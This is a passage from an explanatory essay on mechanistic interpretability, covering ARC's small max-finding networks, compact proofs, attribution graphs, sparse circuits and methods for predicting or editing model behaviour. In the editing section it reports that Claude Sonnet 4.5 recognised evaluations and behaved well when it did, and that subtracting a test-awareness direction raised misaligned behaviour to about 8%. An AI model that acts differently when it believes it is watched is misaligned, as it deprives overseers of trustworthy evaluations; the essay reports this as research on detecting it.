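The first term covers what the researcher had to check about the network. A fact that had a 1 in 2^*k* chance of holding by luck adds *k* bits to this term. The second term covers how unlikely the behaviour still is once the explanation is known. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations.

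| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times in four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half is an OR in the other, so one half is the negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

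Noticing the NOT gates hardly helps by itself, but it is needed for the last step, which explains everything. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. There is no reason to expect an explanation with a lower total than that. Because both terms are in bits, the total also determines how to trade off simplicity against fit, which the tie-breakers in the last section left open. A list of cases is an acceptable explanation if no other explanation has a lower total.

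### Ten parameters

ARC's smallest example has two neurons and reads two numbers, so the second largest is simply the smaller one. ARC found a version of this network that is always right. If *a* and *b* are the two neurons, it updates them by

*a* ← ReLU(−*a* + *b* + *x*), *b* ← ReLU(*a* − *b* − *x*).

After the first number, *a* − *b* equals *x*₀. After the second, *a* is ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and *b* is ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁). The logit for the first position is *a* − *b* and the logit for the second is *b* − *a*, so the position of the smaller number always has the higher logit.

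The trained network is a slightly distorted copy. The difference between its logits, second position minus first, always has the form

Δ = *A x*₀ − *B x*₁, with *A* and *B* positive,

but the values of *A* and *B* depend on which neurons are active. This divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges that meet at the origin. In four of them, it is enough to know which of *A* and *B* is larger to see that the answer is always right. The other two wedges contain the line *x*₀ = *x*₁, where the correct answer changes. There *A* and *B* are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

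The network therefore changes its answer along a line that is slightly tilted from the correct one, by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. It is wrong only for pairs between the two lines. Pairs of independent normal numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is

2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/12,900.

ARC rounds this to 1 in 13,000 and reports that the measured rate is very close. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

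The surprise totals about 40 bits. The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1, account for 14 bits. Comparing *A* with *B* in four wedges adds 4 bits, and their near equality in two wedges adds 11 bits per wedge. Training probably had to make them nearly equal for the network to work, so ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

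Checking wedge by wedge is close to brute force and doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length and the checks soon take more bits than the weights contain. For the 32-parameter network, which has four neurons and reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Its estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling, though ARC is less sure that this amounts to a full understanding. The analysis also led to a hand-built version with 99.99% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for the trained network.

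### A running maximum in two neurons

With 16 neurons and ten steps, even that approach is out of reach, so ARC looked for recognisable parts. After rescaling the neurons, it found that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the rest of the network. Rounding their weights gives

*h*₂ ← ReLU(*h*₂ + *h*₄), *h*₄ ← ReLU(*x* − *h*₂ − *h*₄).

Here is what the two neurons do with the inputs 0.5, −1 and 2:

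| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The sum is the largest number so far. To see that this always holds, call the sum *s*. Neither neuron is ever negative, so neuron 2 simply takes the value *s*, and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(*x* − *s*). The new sum is

*s* + ReLU(*x* − *s*) = max(*s*, *x*).

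The max network in the first section uses this identity. Since *s* starts at zero, it equals max(0, *x*₀, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) after *t* inputs. Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds how much the newest number raised it.

The derivation applies to any sequence of numbers of any length, so it needs no assumption about where the inputs come from. But it assumes that the weights are exactly 0, 1 and −1, and the trained network's weights are only close to these values.

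### Leaving one number out

Neurons 6 and 7 read from neurons 2 and 4 and subtract the newest input:

*h*₆ ← ReLU(*h*₂ − *x*), *h*₇ ← ReLU(*h*₂ + *h*₄ − *x*).

Since ReLU(*a* − *b*) = max(*a*, *b*) − *b*, their values after *t* inputs are

*h*₆ ≈ max(0, *x*₀, …, *x*ₜ₋₃, *x*ₜ₋₁) − *x*ₜ₋₁

*h*₇ ≈ max(0, *x*₀, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) − *x*ₜ₋₁.

Neuron 7 takes the maximum of everything, while neuron 6 leaves out the second-to-last number. Neuron 1 combines all four of these neurons:

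*h*₁ ← ReLU(*h*₂ + *h*₄ + *h*₆ − *h*₇ − *x*).

Substituting the formulas above shows that it leaves out the third-to-last number:

*h*₁ ≈ max(0, *x*₀, …, *x*ₜ₋₄, *x*ₜ₋₂, *x*ₜ₋₁) − *x*ₜ₋₁.

On the inputs 0.5, 2 and −1, neurons 7 and 1 end at 3 and neuron 6 ends at 1.5. Leaving out the 2 lowers the maximum by 1.5, while leaving out the 0.5 doesn't lower it. So the 2 is the largest number, and it exceeds the second largest by 1.5.

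ARC extended the pattern by hand, building a network with 22 neurons that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and uses them to reach 99% accuracy. The hidden state has to record the position of the second-largest number in some other way, because the maxima determine that number's size and the largest number's position, but not where the second-largest number is. For example, the sequences 3, 2, 1 and 3, 1, 2, each followed by seven zeros, have the same ten maxima even though the 2 is in a different position. In both sequences, leaving out the 3 gives a maximum of 2, and leaving out any other number gives 3.

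ARC considers its account of the trained network incomplete for several reasons. The account covers five neurons that each have only a few strong connections, and most of the other 11 are more densely connected. Most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the hand-built network, which is larger. Nobody has worked out how much error the rounded weights introduce, and this error matters more for neurons that depend on several others, such as neuron 1.

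ARC can't turn what it knows into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. The hand-built network's 99% accuracy isn't an adequate estimate for the trained network, because it is off by 3.7 percentage points, and testing the trained network on about 33 random sequences gives a typical error of that size. Like the one-hot attention proxy for bracket matching, the hand-built network does the task better than the real one.

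ARC expects a good estimate would have to combine this kind of feature analysis with the case-by-case checking that worked on the smaller networks, mostly by algorithm rather than by hand. It has posed the problem as an open challenge and says an estimate that matched sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

### What readers found

Several people took up the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. This is unreviewed forum work, and some of it comes with code.

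One reader fitted a formula to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. In the formula, what each neuron receives from the hidden state is approximately

*a*(δ) · *M* + *b*(δ) · max(*S*, 0),

where *M* is the largest number so far, *S* is the second largest so far, and δ is how long ago the largest one occurred. The coefficients *a* and *b* differ between neurons. The fit has an R² of 0.992, which means that it accounts for 99.2% of the variance, though this falls to about 0.95 on some subsets of the data. The reader did not know how the network keeps track of the runner-up's position and had only a partial idea of how the weights lead to the formula.

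ARC's derivation supplies part of the missing reason for three of the four neurons, at least when the largest number so far is positive. Neuron 7 receives *h*₂ + *h*₄, which is always *M*. Neuron 6 receives *h*₂, which leaves out the newest number, so it equals *M* unless the newest number is the largest, in which case it equals max(*S*, 0). Neuron 1 makes the same switch when the largest number came one step earlier. The rounded weights therefore predict coefficients of 1 and 0 that swap at one particular value of δ, and a reader could compare these with the fitted coefficients.

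Keane, another reader, zeroed all the inputs except the two largest and found that the network's accuracy rose to 100%. But ablating neurons nearly always reduced accuracy sharply, so the network appears to use all of them. A small circuit like those in earlier sections is therefore unlikely to reproduce the whole network's behavior.

Keane then studied how the network produces its answer on two-number inputs. The hidden state moves along a spiral with each step, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. This alone doesn't show which number was larger, so the network adds an offset, about a quarter of the size of the main signal, that favours the smaller number's position. The readout needs only two or three dimensions. If the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94–98% of the variance in the logits. If it comes second, a single direction accounts for 87–93%.

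A commenter asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, and pointed out that the correlations would have to be deduced from the weights, not just observed. Keane made progress by working out which neurons are active at each step. Once that is known, each ReLU can be treated as either passing its input on or blocking it, so all the steps combine into a single matrix. Keane did not give an accuracy estimate in the comments.

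### From two numbers back to ten

Accuracy rises from 95.3% to 100% when the eight smaller numbers are removed, so the network's errors come from those numbers. An explanation of how the network handles two numbers could be correct in every detail and still predict none of its errors. Like most IOI circuits, it would describe only how the network succeeds.

The matrices have a similar limitation. Each one is valid for a particular pattern of active neurons, and the other eight numbers can change that pattern. Under ARC's formula, for example, neuron 4 is active whenever a number sets a new positive maximum. That can happen at most twice if only two numbers are nonzero, but it can happen ten times in a full sequence that rises steadily. A matrix computed for the two-number case is then wrong at some steps.

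Zeroing the other numbers can also change the task. If the largest number is 0.3 and the second largest is −0.1, the zeros that replace the rest are all larger than −0.1. Keane does not say in the comment how such sequences were scored.

A researcher could extend the two-number results to the full network by restoring the other eight numbers gradually, multiplying them by a factor that rises from 0 to 1. For every sequence that the network gets wrong, its answer must change at some point. The neurons that switch on or off just before that point would be the obvious ones to study. The researcher could also test the two-number account directly by recording how often it agrees with the network at each value of the factor, separately for the sequences that the network ends up getting right and wrong.

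### Shifted inputs

ARC's post reports no tests on numbers from a different distribution, but its equations are enough to work out which tests would be informative. The rest of this subsection is derived from those equations, and no published experiment has confirmed it.

Multiplying all the inputs by 1,000 is a test the network can't fail. For any positive *c*, ReLU(*cz*) = *c* ReLU(*z*), so without biases, multiplying the inputs by *c* multiplies every neuron's activation and every logit by *c* at every step. The highest logit stays the highest, so the answer is the same apart from rounding errors.

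Adding the same number to every input is a better test. It leaves the correct answer unchanged but can change which inputs are positive, and the explanation depends on that because its maxima all include a zero. If only one of the ten numbers is positive, leaving it out gives a maximum of 0 whatever the second-largest number is, so even that number's value is lost. If all ten are negative, neurons 2 and 4 are both 0, and neurons 1, 6 and 7 all equal the last input with its sign reversed. Any two all-negative sequences that end in the same number therefore give these five neurons the same values, even if their answers differ. The formula the reader fitted has the same problem, since it contains max(*S*, 0).

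Each number is positive half the time, so the chance of having fewer than two positive numbers is

(1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 11/1,024, or about 1.07%.

That is rare enough to go unnoticed in an average score. But subtracting 3 from every number makes it happen in more than 99.9% of sequences.

The trained network may still get such sequences right, because the other 11 neurons, which the explanation doesn't cover, may carry the missing information. Even if it got all of these sequences wrong, they would account for less than a quarter of its errors, because it gets 4.7% of all sequences wrong. The hand-built network gets about 1% wrong, which is close to the 1.07% of sequences that are of this kind. That may be a coincidence, but it would be easy to check by listing the sequences the hand-built network gets wrong.

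A complete explanation can predict much more, as the 10-parameter network shows. Adding *c* to both inputs changes the difference between its logits by *c*(*A* − *B*), and *A* and *B* differ by about one part in 2,048. With *c* = 1,000, the network changes its answer where the two numbers differ by about 0.49, instead of where they are equal. For pairs of standard normal numbers shifted this way, the explanation therefore predicts that the error rate will rise from 1 in 13,000 to roughly 1 in 8, which a researcher could check in seconds.

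We can derive the 432-parameter network's behavior only in the limit of very large *c*. The ten shifted numbers are then almost equal relative to their size, so the network's answer approaches the one it gives for ten equal numbers. Unless the highest logits for ten equal numbers are exactly tied, a large enough *c* will lead to the same answer for nearly every sequence. ARC's explanation of five neurons is not enough to work out how large *c* has to be.

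ARC is interested in such estimates partly because of cases like this. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argues that failures too rare for sampling to detect can become much more likely when the input distribution shifts.

### Proving a lower bound

A proof that a model's accuracy is at least some figure is stronger than an estimate of that accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) gave such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. They trained 151 of these from different random seeds, and the average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences was 99.92%.

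The mechanism is simple. The head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write 102 proof strategies, of which these are a sample:

| Strategy | What it uses | Average accuracy proved | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
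| Cubic | The separate paths through the network | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | Also, how attention depends on the size of a number | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of bounding sums | The same | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof is named for its number of steps, which grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs. It checks only simple sequences with at most three different numbers, because Gross and colleagues showed that the network is right on a full sequence if it is right on the simple ones related to it. This proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof reduces the computation by a further factor of 16, but guarantees an accuracy another 25 points lower.

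The loss comes from how a proof treats whatever the explanation does not cover. The proof has to replace it with the value that does the most damage, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. Small errors can then add up quickly. If ten components each contribute an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, the proof has to allow for a total error of 1, though independent errors of that size would typically add up to about 0.3.

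In these transformers, the attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and a single direction describes the product very well. But when Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices one at a time and assumed the worst combination of errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy they could prove was trivial. Multiplying out the matrices would avoid this, but a compact proof is meant to save that computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up.

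Unlike every test in the earlier sections, a proof covers inputs nobody has tried. But it still depends on a distribution. A lower bound of 95.31% allows errors on up to about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and another source of inputs might draw mostly from those. The bound also concerns accuracy rather than agreement, so it doesn't identify which sequences the network gets wrong.

The tightness of a bound can also be used to score the explanation behind it. Some proofs treated the attention scores as varying along one direction, and their bounds tended to be tighter for networks in which this was closer to the truth. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the accuracy of this approximation explained about 41% of the variation in tightness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see this as a general method for grading explanations of a mechanism, since preferring tight bounds favors accurate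 explanations and preferring short proofs favors simple ones.

### Estimates without guarantees

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but thinks that provable guarantees will not be workable for large networks. Many facts seem to hold only because nothing prevents them, and such facts are very hard to prove. For instance, about a tenth of the decimal digits of π appear to be zeros, but no one has proved it. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise*, ARC proposes assuming there is no further structure until someone points it out, and then revising the estimate. ARC tried this on the transformers that Gross and colleagues had studied, following roughly the same steps as the cubic proof but approximating the errors instead of bounding them. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

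Such an estimate can be wrong. If the rounding errors in neurons 2, 4, 6 and 7 tended to push neuron 1 in the same direction, an estimate that treated them as independent would be inaccurate, and the error would not show up in the calculation. So the estimate needs the same kind of test as any other explanation.

The clearest progress since January has been on a different kind of network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied MLPs with random, untrained weights. Their method starts with a description of the input distribution and works out how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. It tracks averages, how neurons vary together, and some higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. In networks with 256 neurons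 per layer, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling for the same compute with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The method also did well on rare events. Using about as much compute as it takes to run 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities 100 times too small for that many samples to detect, and its relative error was less than 30%.

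The 432-parameter network is a poor match for this method. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to

(*L*/*n*)^*K*,

where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* the number of neurons in each, and *K* the highest order of cumulant that the method tracks. For four layers of 256 neurons and *K* = 3, this is about 0.000004. If each of the ten steps in ARC's network counts as a layer of 16 neurons, it is 0.24. The comparison is only rough, since ARC's network uses the same weights at every step. A bigger difference is that its weights are not random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues list narrow, very deep and trained networks among the open problems, and think that for trained networks the method would probably need to know how training arrived at the weights.

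In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* on 31 August 2026, Hilton (2026) again proposed that matching sampling at the same compute would be a practical intermediate target for networks of this size. Hilton calls this "surprisingly difficult to achieve" in the abstract and announces no solution there for the 432-parameter network.

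## What a partial explanation can be used for

A researcher who uses the IOI circuit to choose the next experiment loses an afternoon if the circuit turns out to be wrong. Someone who uses it to guarantee that GPT-2 small never names the wrong person needs it to be right about every sentence the network will ever be given. Between these extremes, in roughly increasing order of how much they demand of the explanation, are finding inputs that make a network fail, predicting which of its answers are wrong, and editing its behaviour, though it also matters which parts of the explanation are missing.

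### Suggesting experiments

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model produced one output from one prompt. Its main use is to suggest experiments. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. It does this with millions of units called features. Few are active at once, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
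2. Run the original model on the prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed.
3. Add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is the feature's activation multiplied by a weight, and the contributions to a feature add up to its total input.
5. Remove the features and connections that matter least to the output.

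Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had two paths from Dallas to Austin, one through Texas and one direct. The path through Texas suggested an experiment in which they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

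Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method loses parts of the model's computation at several stages. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model without error terms, its top answer matched the model's on 50% of prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence. Removing the less important parts of a graph typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, with a 20% reduction in the share of behaviour the graph explains.

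Because an attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, it shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend, so an attribution graph would miss the central step.

The error terms make up any difference between the graph's output and the model's on the prompt in question, so the exact match between them is not evidence that the graph's mechanism is right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the graph to an approximation of a curve near one point, which matches the curve at that point and diverges from it further away.

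None of this matters much if the researcher then runs the experiment. A graph that shows one real path out of five still gives the researcher something to test. But an experiment whose result can't contradict the graph doesn't test it. In their interventions, Lindsey and colleagues held activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer were bound to agree with the graph. They therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's output. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools.

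### Finding inputs that break the network

The best example of an explanation that predicts failures comes from a network designed to be easy to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task with everything else fixed at its average over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) network that predicted text equally well.

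They traced one circuit completely. Its task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
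3. The sign of the copied signal determines which mark the network outputs.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and nine connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, though, so the circuit is a complete account of the task but not of everything those components do.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with "]" or "]]". One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, which gives

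signal = *v* × (number of open brackets) / (number of tokens),

where *v* is the strength of the signal for one bracket. A later head compares this with a threshold and outputs "]]" if it is high enough. The following example uses *v* = 1 and an invented threshold of 0.07:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Signal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] |
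| Flat list after a comment containing a stray "[" | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of misleading input, and the model failed on each. The failure on long lists occurred in the full network as well as in the isolated circuit, and it varied with the strength of the averaged signal. Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists, so the weakness is not unique to sparse networks. This doesn't prove that the dense models also compute an average, since long lists could be hard for other reasons.

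Gao and colleagues' account left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with a combined 1,217 connections, and they were only "reasonably confident" of the three steps they described. These omissions are tolerable for this use because every suggested input can be run on the full network, and a false alarm wastes only one run. Missing detail about the computation is more serious. "The network counts brackets" would have been a fair summary, but a reader couldn't have predicted either failure from it. A reader who knows that the head takes an average and never subtracts anything for a bracket that isn't part of the list can predict both.

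A third circuit determines whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, and a later head uses that name to find the definition and copy the type. Gao and colleagues inferred this by inspecting the circuit, which was harder to untangle. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents it as a partial explanation that still predicts behaviour. The explanation could be tested with a program that defines "current" first as a set and then as a string. The later head should find the name at both definitions, so unless something else marks the newer one, the explanation predicts more errors than with a single definition.

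Gao and colleagues chose these three circuits because they looked simple. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This suggests that the three circuits were not rare exceptions. However, the models in the follow-up were still small, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

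### Predicting when an answer will be wrong

Finding some failures is easier than saying, for each new input, whether the network's answer is likely to be wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. They used five tasks:

- IOI;
- PriceTag, which asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds;
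- RAVEL, which asks for facts about people, places and other things;
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects;
- UnlearnHP, which tests whether the model follows an instruction.

Only for IOI and PriceTag did they consider the mechanism clearly known.

They compared several ways to predict errors. The simplest uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Another trains a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish right from wrong answers using the model's activations. Their own main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model is using its normal mechanism. On IOI, it works like this:

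1. Use DAS, the search method from the dispute over the IOI position signal, to find the directions that carry this signal on familiar inputs.
2. Run the model on a new sentence and take its position signal. Suppose the signal means "answer with the first name".
3. Insert this signal into familiar sentences with known answers, such as one about Alice and Peter.
4. Check how reliably the model now answers with the first name, Alice. If it often doesn't, treat the answer to the new sentence as suspect.

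The scores below use the same scale as those for the condensed circuits, where guessing scores 0.5. Each cell shows the score on familiar inputs, then the score on changed inputs.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
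| IOI, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.796 → 0.693 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.924 → 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

The ordinary probe matches or beats counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks when the inputs are familiar, but it does much worse than counterfactual simulation when the inputs are changed. Huang and colleagues tested ten such changes. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

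The margin depends on how the researcher scores the output. For PriceTag and UnlearnHP, the scores in the table are based on the answer extracted from the model's text. Using the first few tokens instead gives 0.624 and 0.655 on the changed inputs, no better than confidence. On familiar MMLU questions, confidence beat counterfactual simulation. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how little anyone knows about the mechanism. MMLU questions on law and algebra may have little in common except their format.

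The near-perfect IOI scores are limited evidence that the method would help in practice. To apply the method, a researcher has to know which position the signal should indicate, and Huang and colleagues allow this to come from either the new sentence or the model's answer. A researcher who gets it from the sentence has already worked out the correct answer and could compare it with the model's without using the method. If it comes from the model's answer, a model that confidently stored the wrong position could pass. RAVEL is better evidence because no simple rule gives the answers.

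When errors are rare, even a warning system that scores well can raise many false alarms. Suppose a model is wrong on 4% of inputs, and the system catches 90% of the errors but also flags 10% of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 36 errors and 96 correct answers, so nearly three quarters of its warnings are false.

An account that covers only how the network succeeds can still help detect the network's errors. Most IOI circuits reproduce few of these errors, but counterfactual simulation only needs to detect that the usual mechanism has broken down. For this, the account must cover the step where errors arise, and understanding that one step is more useful than understanding five that always work. Some representations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not it goes wrong later.

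### Editing behaviour

An edit can work even if nobody knows how the network computes the thing being edited. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%.

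Nanda and colleagues cite this as a case in which partial understanding was enough. The edit only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, so 8% is not necessarily the rate at which it would misbehave if it never recognised one. They also point out that it is hard to verify that such a change comes from reduced awareness of testing rather than a side effect. A useful control would be to subtract unrelated directions of the same size. If that raised the rate as much, it would count against the explanation, even though the original edit had the intended effect.

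Gao and colleagues used an explanation of one network to edit another. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon had a weaker effect.

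For someone editing a model, the most serious gap in a partial explanation is a missed second route to the same behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt they investigated, including the direct path from Dallas to Austin. If someone blocks only the path through Texas, the model may still answer "Austin", much as GPT-2 small can fall back on its backup heads. Editing a component that has several functions also changes behaviour that nobody meant to change. For the string-closing circuit, the 32 connections outside it are the obvious places to check for this.

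If an edit is active only on inputs that someone has tested, the explanation behind it doesn't have to cover other inputs. It still has to describe correctly what a component does, as the rival accounts of the small XOR network showed.

### Ruling behaviour out

A claim that a network will never do something covers every component and every input within range, so a single unexamined component or input can make it false. Finding nothing is weak evidence for such a claim, as Lindsey and colleagues' search for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows. When the model wrote rhyming couplets, features for the planned rhyme were often active before the line began, and changing them changed the line. But Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

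How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how often the method would have found a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and that the method never raises false alarms. If it detects a quarter of such mechanisms, a clean result lowers the chance only to

0.1 × 0.75 / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 7.7%.

If it detected 99%, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. The one-quarter detection rate is an assumption borrowed from the share of prompts with satisfying graphs, not a measurement. Lindsey and colleagues reach the same conclusion without numbers, writing that finding no problem would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking a model safe.

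Some incomplete accounts can still rule something out. A proof can limit how much harm the unexplained parts can do, as compact proofs do for very small transformers. A narrow account may also be enough if a filter rejects every input outside its range. In a sparse network, a zero weight between two components rules out a direct effect on every input, though not an indirect effect through other components. Each of these limits the consequences of what the account leaves unexplained, which even a high average score does not do.

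### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers disagree about whether the most demanding uses are worth pursuing. Leo Gao, who led the sparse-circuits work, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time. The resulting picture is incomplete and can be badly misleading, while a proper debugger exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

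ARC shares this goal but expects to rely mostly on algorithms to reach it. Its account of the 432-parameter network is only partial, which shows that both programmes are still far from the goal.

A commenter on Gao's post replies that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Looking up the relevant detail for each question doesn't solve this, because an overlooked structure elsewhere might invalidate the answer. The commenter once hoped for strong arguments that fall short of proof, but became less optimistic because networks compensate for damage and contain components that work against the answer. This objection is persuasive against complete human understanding, but it doesn't rule out ARC's version, in which no person has to keep the details in mind.

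Another commenter asks what would happen if researchers could explain every small region of the data but had no explanation for the whole. ARC's wedge-by-wedge account of its ten-parameter network is one such case. It works because the wedges cover every input and it is easy to tell which one an input is in. A language model might need far too many regions, and nobody knows where their boundaries are.

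A lack of progress on its own measures would count against the ambitious programme. Gao wants to replace parts of a model with their explanations, or apply causal scrubbing, without degrading performance. By the strictest measures Gao can think of, every existing technique scores exactly zero. The case for the programme would weaken if scores stayed there while researchers kept improving the methods, or if sparse circuits stopped being readable in models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. An estimate for ARC's network that matched sampling would strengthen the case.

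Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind no longer have complete reverse engineering as their main aim. They now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable stand-in they can study in current models (a proxy task), and try the simplest methods first. They changed course partly because of their experience with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features much as transcoders do for MLPs. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these reconstructed activations, but could not tell how much a smaller error mattered. They learned more when they tested a concrete prediction, that classifiers built on these features would work better out of distribution, and found that it mostly failed.

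The usual objection is that this approach favours work with a visible payoff. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Nanda and colleagues allow curiosity-driven research but aim to limit it to about two weeks before looking for a task that can validate it. They also acknowledge that proxies can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit statements of an intention to lie would pass its test but miss real deception.

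Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that the ambitious programme will succeed, and they want to judge it by its results on tasks. The most relevant evidence would be a detailed circuit explanation that beats prompting, probes and other simple methods on a problem chosen beforehand. Huang and colleagues' results are a step in that direction, since knowing which activations matter helped most when the inputs changed. But their method needed only one or two variables from each mechanism, so the results support the usefulness of partial understanding more than that of complete understanding.

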